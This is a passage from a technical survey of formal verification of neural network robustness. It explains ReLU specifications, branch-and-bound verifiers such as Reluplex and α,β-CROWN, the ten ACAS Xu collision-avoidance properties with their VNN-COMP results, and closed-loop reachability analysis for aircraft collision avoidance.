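# Formal verification of neural network robustness in aviation and medicine

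## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, by computation, that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set, or finding an input that violates the requirement. The approach comes from conventional software and chip design, where engineers have used it on compilers, operating-system kernels and digital circuits. In aviation, researchers have applied it to networks that recommend manoeuvres when two aircraft come close, and to networks that steer by camera. In medicine, they have applied it to networks that predict glucose levels or read scans. An error in any of these networks can injure someone, and there are far too many possible inputs to test one by one.

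### Networks, specifications and tests

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In a feed-forward network the numbers move in one direction only, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden node multiplies the values from the layer before it by constants called weights, adds up the results together with a further constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

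ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative input with zero. Researchers call it active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. For a whole hidden layer, the rule is V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where V_i is the column of values in layer i, W_i the table of weights and B_i the column of biases. The output layer usually has no ReLU. The weights are set during training, using examples. After training they are fixed, so the network is an ordinary arithmetic formula whose properties can be studied by mathematical proof.

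Even a small network's arithmetic can be hard to read. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden ReLUs and one output. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and its purpose is harder to guess. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). A tester might conclude from these results that it also computes the larger input, with an error of at most about 0.2, but it returns 107.9 for (100, 0).

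More tests would make such a surprise less likely but could not rule it out. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) states that testing can at best give a statistical bound on failures. That bound also depends on the test cases resembling what the system will meet in use. Earlier certification work for an aircraft collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) judged this insufficient for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and faults can lie between any two tested points. A proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

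To prove anything, one first needs a specification: a requirement written as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. The usual form, as in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), is a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. The network N meets the specification if

for all x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(N(x)).

For Bollig's second network, Φ might require both inputs to be between 0 and 100, and Ψ might require the output to be within 1 of the larger input. The network violates this specification at the input (100, 0). If Ψ instead allows an error of up to 8, the network satisfies the specification for all inputs that meet Φ.

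A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns one of three answers. It may report that the specification is proved, report a violation with a counterexample (a concrete input on which the specification fails), or reach no verdict, usually because time runs out. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no such quick check for an answer of "proved". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, whose rules reflect this difference. When two verifiers disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce a valid counterexample. In the contest's main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 specifications and refuted 1,182.

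### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLUs and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The specification is that y ≤ 1.5 for every such x. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to establish by calculation that the specification holds.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, the most basic kind of bound propagation, which computes ranges through the network layer by layer. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x. The ReLU turns each of these ranges into [0, 1], and adding them gives y in [0, 2]. This fails to prove y ≤ 1.5 because the upper end of the computed range is 2. For y to reach 2, both ReLUs would have to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it treats the two nodes' ranges separately, ignoring that both depend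 on x.

Splitting on the sign of x restores the connection between ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every allowed x, so y ≤ 1 and the specification holds.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains the true one. If it had computed [0, 1.4] in the example, the proof would have been valid. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every question it accepts. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes that interval arithmetic without splitting is incomplete, and in the example extra time would not help. Case splitting makes the verifier complete because within each case every ReLU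 is either the identity or zero, so the network is a linear function and a standard solver can find its exact maximum. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.9, the case x ≥ 0 would have produced the counterexample x = 1.

Tighter bounds can sometimes avoid the split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Linear bound propagation does the same thing, carrying linear bounds through the network instead of plain ranges. In larger networks, these bounds can also be too loose, which leads to what *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls a false alarm, in which the computed bounds violate the specification even though the network satisfies it.

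The best current verifiers therefore combine the two techniques in a loop called branch-and-bound. As *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes it, the verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they settle the question. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and computes tighter bounds for each. It continues until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample. Splitting the range of an input, such as x, also works but becomes inefficient when the network has many inputs.

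Even if a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the organisers still found 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. To catch such errors, the competition includes some problems whose correct answers are known in advance.

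### Why the number of cases explodes

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so the two ReLUs in the worked example allow four combinations. Two of these can occur only at x = 0, which leaves the two cases above. In general, n ReLUs allow 2ⁿ combinations, each a separate linear problem. A modest network of 300 ReLUs allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

No known method avoids this growth in every instance, and there is a theoretical reason to expect none. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a short certificate allows a quick check that the answer is yes. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Their argument translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false makes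 a whole list of clauses true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up all the clauses. Its output reaches the number of clauses only if a single assignment makes every one of them true, so a verifier that could always find such an input quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

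The published proof had gaps. A network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.4, and the part of the construction meant to rule these out did not do so. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired it with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also replaced the argument that solutions are quick to check. Their certificate lists which ReLUs are active, and a linear solver can do the rest in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, and if their number stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

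The NP-complete problem is the search for a violation. Proving that a specification holds for all inputs is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete. The proof remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows the same for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four nodes wide. Having few inputs therefore does not by itself make a collision-avoidance network easy to verify.

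All of this concerns the worst case. In practice, bounds often show that a given ReLU is active, or inactive, over the entire input set, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it. The 2026 competition included questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 questions undecided, after 1,000 seconds each, in a set of 60,000 about image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. On one of the six networks, it left about one question in seven undecided.

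### Local and global robustness

Those questions all asked about robustness, the property that researchers have studied most. Write f for the network and class(f(x)) for the label it assigns to x. The network is locally robust at a given input x, for a distance δ, if

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ⇒ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The double bars denote a distance, commonly the largest change in any single input value. With that choice, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ means that no value changes by more than δ. The inputs x′ that satisfy this condition form the perturbation set. Because x is given, its label can be computed beforehand, which leaves a specification of the usual kind with x′ as its only variable.

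Suppose the network of the worked example labels an input "high" when y > 0.5 and "low" otherwise. At x = 0.8 with δ = 0.2, every x′ lies between 0.6 and 1 and gets the label "high", so the network is locally robust there. It is not locally robust at x = 0.55 with δ = 0.1, because x′ = 0.48 is within the allowed range and gets the label "low". Any threshold has inputs just on either side of it, so this result does not mean the network is faulty. A proof of robustness at one point does not cover points outside its perturbation set.

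Global robustness removes the dependence on a chosen point. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, it limits how far each output may move between any two nearby inputs:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ⇒ |f(x)_j − f(x′)_j| ≤ ε for every output j.

The worked example satisfies this with ε = δ, because the absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves do. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) also gives a stricter form for classifiers, in which the two labels must agree. Almost no useful classifier can satisfy that form, because nearby inputs on opposite sides of a threshold get different labels.

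Both x and x′ now vary, so no single run of the network can violate the condition. An output of 0.7, for example, can be judged only against the output for a neighbouring input. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty. To check one with an ordinary verifier, Athavale and colleagues use self-composition, which treats two copies of the network, one fed x and the other x′, as a single larger network. A counterexample is then a pair of inputs. The larger network has twice as many ReLUs, which squares the number of possible cases, and the verifier must cover the entire input space. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

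### Named inputs and pixels

Every specification so far requires that someone can write down the set of inputs it covers, and whether they can depends on what the inputs represent.

One input to a collision-avoidance network might be the distance to the other aircraft, which engineers call the intruder. Distances of 400, 450 and 500 feet each describe a possible situation, so an engineer could require that the network never report the way is clear when the intruder is within 500 feet and a few degrees of straight ahead, at any speed the two aircraft can reach. Each limit has a unit and a reason behind it, and a pilot could dispute it. The requirement covers a continuous range of encounters, almost none of which has been simulated. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite collision avoidance as a case where specifications are easy to state because each input has an explicit meaning.

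A single pixel value, such as "pixel 3,412 is 0.7", doesn't describe a situation. The pixel may belong to a runway, a cloud or a wing, and its brightness alone has no bearing on the right answer. Setting limits on every pixel doesn't help either. One image classifier with 138 million parameters takes 150,528 input values. Wide limits on those values allow mostly visual noise, for which no right answer exists, while narrow limits allow only slight variations of one picture. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones.

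The output condition is also hard to define formally. To require that a network find every aircraft in view, we need a formula for when an image contains an aircraft. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot define them mathematically. Bollig adds that anyone who could write the definition would probably not need the network.

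Work on image networks has largely fallen back on properties such as local robustness because they require no description of what an image shows, as *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) remarks. Verification then covers small perturbations of a picture with a known label. In one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks, each colour value may change by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls such specifications overfitted because they certify only the neighbourhoods of the reference pictures. A new patient's scan will almost always lie outside these neighbourhoods.

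One way to recover named inputs is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. The model turns an aircraft's position on the taxiway into pixels, so the specification can be written in terms of that position. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a second neural network, trained to produce the images, as the camera model. The resulting guarantee covers every image the second network can generate, and its value for a real camera depends on how closely those images match the camera's own.

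## Proving properties of single collision-avoidance advisories

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to do its central task, choosing a manoeuvre when another aircraft comes near. These networks have been a standard test case for verifiers since 2017.

### The system and its 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which engineers developed in response to mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer design. Its developers model an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the aircraft move partly at random and sensors measure their positions imperfectly. Solving the model gives each manoeuvre in each situation a score that weighs the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu is the unmanned version and recommends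 only horizontal turns.

Katz and colleagues describe seven inputs. The ranges below are the widest that they used in verification.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
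| v_own | speed of the aircraft | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| τ | time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | five values |

The output is a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its present course. "Weak left" and "weak right" are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" are turns at 3 degrees per second.

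The developers stored these scores in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it. They tried replacing it with a single neural network, then switched to 45 smaller ones to speed up each calculation. Each network covers one of five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of τ, so it takes only the remaining five inputs. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights and biases. Together the networks occupy less than 3 megabytes. Early results showed no loss of safety, and in some cases the networks did better than the table because their scores vary continuously, while the table holds values only at separate points.

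The networks are an early research prototype. ACAS Xu's developers focused on the table, and no collision-avoidance system in service appears to use the networks.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier called Reluplex to check these networks. Its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex alone can't handle ReLUs because they aren't linear, and splitting all 300 of them into cases would take far too long. Reluplex therefore delays splitting as long as possible.

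The paper demonstrates the method on a network with one input x, two hidden ReLUs and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the same function as in the previous section's worked example. (The paper describes the output as always equal to the input, which is true for the inputs used here but not for negative ones.) The method checks whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Such an x would be a counterexample to the specification that y stays below 0.5.

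Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the value that goes in and f for the value that comes out. The network becomes three linear equations and two ReLU conditions:

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

f₁ = ReLU(b₁), f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

All variables start at 0. The algorithm then repairs one violation at a time, even if the repair breaks something else.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still violated |
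|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y, and f₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Simplex makes the linear repairs with an operation called a pivot. It keeps each equation solved for one variable, whose value follows from the others and cannot be set directly. For example, the third equation starts as a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂, where a₃ is a helper variable that must equal 0. Raising y to 0.5 also raises a₃ to 0.5. The pivot rearranges the equation into f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃. The algorithm can then set a₃ back to 0, which makes f₁ equal 0.5. The last two rows of the table are produced in the same way. Simplex lacks the step that raises b₁, which repairs a ReLU condition by changing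 one variable of the pair to fit the other.

The search ends with x = 0.5, which does give an output of 0.5, and it never had to split a ReLU.

When no solution exists, Reluplex proves this mainly by tightening the bounds on each variable. Suppose the question had been whether y can reach 1.5. Since x is at least 0, b₂ is never positive, so the second ReLU is inactive and f₂ is 0. The first ReLU is active, so f₁ equals x and is at most 1. The output therefore cannot exceed 1, and the search stops without splitting on either ReLU.

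In larger networks, the limits often don't settle whether a ReLU is active or inactive. Reluplex splits such a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it, then treats the two cases separately. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for tighter limits to settle the rest. If a contradiction turns up after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, the program can undo the last three at once. Katz and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete, but their program rounds numbers, which weakens the guarantee in practice.

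"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, each of which had a solution, with a limit of four hours per problem. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The times below are totals over all the networks for which the verifier returned an answer.

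| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: no clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
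| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
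| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Each short description stands for exact limits on the inputs. For property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its relative heading ψ is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft flies at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. For every combination of values within these limits, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score.

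The proofs exclude the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another 60 seconds. In those cases, "clear of conflict" can be the right advisory even when an intruder is straight ahead.

Property 1 took a lot of computation to check because it covers a much larger region of inputs. The intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (a little over nine nautical miles) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The two angles can take any value. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations for each network, which shows how much work the tightened limits saved.

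Property 2 covers the same region and failed on 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour later proved acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may recommend another turn even if the intruder is far away. This explains why clear of conflict is not the best advisory, but explains less well why it is the worst of the five, below turns in the opposite direction. Since the aircraft follows only the best advisory, the order of the others does not directly affect its flight. The counterexamples revealed that the requirement was probably stricter than necessary.

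Reluplex also refuted property 8, and this result pointed to a fault in the network. The property permits only two advisories when an intruder is behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading, with 100 seconds left before vertical separation is lost. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave a different advisory, which also disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

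Property 7 is the only one of the ten that covers a network's entire input space: every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and every speed. The previous advisory is clear of conflict and τ is again 100 seconds. Reluplex could neither prove nor refute the property.

### Robustness at five points

Writing each of the ten properties required knowledge of collision avoidance. Specifying robustness requires less, because for almost any network, a small change of input should not cause a large change of output. The Reluplex team make this point in a companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). In their main paper, they tested local robustness for one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrarily chosen points. In the table, "proved" means that no input within δ of the point gets a different advisory.

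| Point | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuted | refuted | refuted | proved | proved | 1,064 |
| 2 | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved | about 7,400 |
| 3 | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved | 1,452 |
| 4 | refuted | refuted | refuted | proved | proved | 2,810 |
| 5 | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved | 20,462 |

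Proofs took longer for larger regions because a wider range of inputs leaves more ReLUs undecided. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

The results are harder to interpret than those for the ten properties. A single δ cannot sensibly apply to feet, radians and feet per second, so it presumably refers to inputs rescaled to a common range. If that range has length 1, δ = 0.1 allows a change of about 6,000 feet in distance and 36 degrees in each angle. A correct system might well have to change its advisory within a region that large, so the refutations at points 1 and 4 may simply mean that these points lie near a boundary between two advisories. Katz and colleagues accept that each point needs its own threshold, but they have no automatic way to choose it.

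The companion paper tries a definition that avoids the problem at boundaries by requiring each score to change by less than ε, whether or not the advisory changes. With δ fixed at 0.018, three of five points passed for ε = 0.01, four for ε = 0.02 and all five for ε = 0.03. The slowest of these proofs took 38,161 seconds on one machine and 9,145 seconds on five.

Katz and colleagues could not verify global robustness for the ACAS Xu networks. They could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. A global check doubles the number of ReLUs and covers such a large input region that the verifier can fix few of them as active or inactive without case splitting.

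### What faster verifiers changed

Later verifiers check the same properties in seconds. Some of the speedup is due to better hardware, but much of it comes from different ways of computing what a network can output.

One of these represents regions as star sets. A star set is a centre c plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear limits P on the weights:

{ c + a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k, where the weights a₁, …, a_k satisfy P }

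Passing a star set through a layer's weights and biases gives another star set with a new centre and vectors but the same limits on the a's. If a ReLU can be either active or inactive, the verifier splits the set in two. It requires the ReLU's input to be at least 0 in one part and at most 0 in the other, where it also sets the output to 0.

The small network from the Reluplex example shows the benefit. For x between −1 and 1, the inputs to the two ReLUs are (x, −x), which form a line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The ReLUs turn this segment into two shorter ones, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). On both segments the coordinates sum to at most 1, which is the network's exact maximum output. Interval arithmetic would keep the full square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is why its bound was 2.

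The number of exact star sets still grows as the verifier splits ReLUs. The verifier nnenum therefore starts with faster approximations and uses more precise sets where necessary. NNV, another verifier built on star sets, can also trace a violation back through the layers and display the complete set of inputs that cause it.

Other verifiers combine linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, as described in the previous section. The leading example, α,β-CROWN, is named after two refinements. The first concerns the lower bound on a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), and the program adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The second, β, includes the conditions from earlier splits in the bounds, so the program can avoid solving a full linear problem for each case. Graphics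 processors handle these calculations quickly. Dividing the input ranges also works well for ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs, and the verifier PyRAT can do this for small networks.

The annual competition VNN-COMP includes the ten properties as a benchmark. It runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these results:

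| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 99.5% |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 86.6% |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 59.1% |

On most questions, nnenum took one to three seconds, though a couple took about a minute. α,β-CROWN usually took six to nine seconds, about six of which appear to be start-up time.

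Unlike the others, SobolBox samples many inputs and then searches around the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound, since a violation can lie between the samples. It received a penalty on one ACAS Xu question, for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample.

The competition numbers its questions without naming the properties, but they seem to follow the original order. The only violations in the part of the list that would cover properties 3 and 4 are on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded, which fits that order. If they do follow it, property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, took nnenum 4.7 seconds. Property 7 is false, because α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds, including start-up. The network can therefore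 recommend a strong turn even though vertical separation will last another 100 seconds.

Finding a counterexample can be much quicker than proving that none exists, and current tools take advantage of this. NNV, for example, runs a fixed number of simulations before it attempts a proof.

Three tools solve every question, so the benchmark no longer separates the best verifiers. One response is Relusplitter, a program that turns a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It rewrites ReLUs that were always active or always inactive over the input region so that verifiers can no longer determine their state in advance. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of a set of such problems derived from ACAS Xu and several image networks, and nnenum solved 11%. Because the rewriting makes verification harder without changing the network's behaviour, a verifier's speed on one network of 300 ReLUs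 is a poor guide to its speed on another.

The 2026 competition kept the 186 questions and the time limit. Ladner and colleagues also list two new benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, with 50 questions each. Their names, "monotonic" and "isomorphic", suggest that one tests whether a score moves in a single direction as an input grows, and that the other compares networks. Unlike the older specification format, the competition's new one can express conditions on several networks, or on several runs of one network, which also makes it suitable for global robustness.

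The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, combines star sets, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### What physical units made possible

Because τ is a time in seconds, Katz and colleagues could judge that properties 3 and 4 should not apply to three of the networks.

Units also make counterexamples useful. A counterexample to property 8 is a specific encounter with a distance, two angles and two speeds. Engineers could compare it with the lookup table and their simulations, and conclude that the network was wrong. For property 2, they used the same kind of evidence to conclude that the network's behaviour was acceptable. A counterexample for an image classifier is often a picture with faint noise added, and what an engineer should conclude from it is much less clear.

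The regions can also be far larger than the neighbourhood of a single test point. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and all speeds in the usual range, for an intruder more than 0.7 radians (40 degrees) from straight ahead and on an almost exactly opposite heading.

### Why ten true properties would not amount to "avoids collisions"

Even if all ten properties held, an aircraft that followed the networks' advisories could still collide with another. The properties are open-loop because each concerns a single run of a network and leaves out how the aircraft then moves. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property that depends on a series of advisories, how quickly the aircraft carries them out and what the intruder does in the meantime.

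Property 3 covers cases in which the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. To prevent a collision, the system would have had to recommend a turn much earlier, at distances that property 3 does not cover. The property also does not specify which turn the network must recommend, so a network that always recommended turning towards the intruder would satisfy it.

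The proved properties also cover little of the input space. The region of property 3 occupies about one part in 40 million of the volume that its five inputs span. A dangerous region deserves attention even if it is small, but the ten properties do not divide the whole space into regions with a known correct answer, and the only property that spans all of it appears to be false.

In flight, the system selects a network based on the previous advisory and τ, so it may switch networks as the advisory changes and τ falls. A verifier that checks each network separately cannot detect a harmful sequence of advisories, such as a left turn followed by a right turn that cancels it, because each advisory might satisfy the property that applies to it.

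Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the system avoids collisions. They suggested combining their method with earlier work on the ACAS X lookup table, which had identified regions of the input space from which no collision can occur. Proving that the system avoids collisions would need a model of how both aircraft move between advisories. Researchers have since added such models and found simulated encounters in which aircraft collide while following the networks' advisories.

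## Horizontal collision avoidance over a whole encounter

A single advisory has little effect. At 200 feet per second, a weak turn moves an aircraft 2.6 feet sideways in the first second, but about 7,600 feet if the aircraft holds the turn for a minute. The turn also changes the distance and angles that the next network uses to choose an advisory. An encounter that begins at the edge of the system's range often lasts a minute or more, which requires at least sixty network runs at one advisory per second.

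To prove a closed-loop property, a verifier must cover every sequence of advisories that can occur. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state that the system can reach from given starting states. In collision avoidance, a state consists of the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

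### Following every encounter forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that a simplified horizontal system prevents every near mid-air collision under certain assumptions. A near mid-air collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. They built their own system, HorizontalCAS, because parts of the ACAS X family were still under development and not public. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ. The aircraft always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, so each network's only inputs are two coordinates for the intruder's relative position and one angle for its relative heading. Each network has 125 ReLUs, compared with 300 in the ACAS Xu networks.

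The method divides the space of positions and headings into 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells close to the aircraft. For each cell c, a verifier called ReluVal finds the set A(c) of all advisories that a network might give in that cell. This took 14.8 billion queries, one for each combination of cell, network and advisory, and 227 hours of processor time.

The next step is to compute a region Move(c, a) that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second after receiving advisory a in cell c. If R_t is the set of cells reachable after t seconds, then

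R_(t+1) = all cells that overlap Move(c, a) for some c in R_t and some a in A(c).

The calculation starts with every cell at τ = 80 seconds. At each step it adds the cells at the edge of sensor range, since a new intruder may appear there. As τ falls, the advisories keep all intruders out of a region around the aircraft. When τ reached 0, this region covered the whole near mid-air collision zone. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds later, so the guarantee has no time limit. The guaranteed minimum separation is 1,046 feet.

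The computed reachable set is larger than the true one for two reasons. If a network recommends a left turn in one half of a cell and a right turn in the other, the method allows both turns from every point in the cell. And if Move(c, a) touches only the corner of a cell, the whole cell counts as reachable. A proof of safety is still sound, but a failed proof may be a false alarm, since the path to the collision may exist only in the enlarged set.

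The errors build up with every step. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a controller usually performs better when it acts more often, but is then harder to verify because the same period contains more steps.

The safety proof for HorizontalCAS assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the aircraft turns at exactly the specified rate. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the reachable set included a near mid-air collision. Networks they retrained with a lower penalty for alerts tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but issued more alerts. A first attempt to prove safety with both aircraft at equal speeds failed, at least partly because of the errors in the reachable set. An attempt with position errors of up to 5% also failed. Many cells then allowed both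 strong left and strong right turns, so the analysis could not rule out that the aircraft would keep reversing its turn until the intruder reached it.

### Rounding the state and stepping backwards

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the original 45 ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. It changed the approach by rounding the state before each run of a network and by working backwards from collisions.

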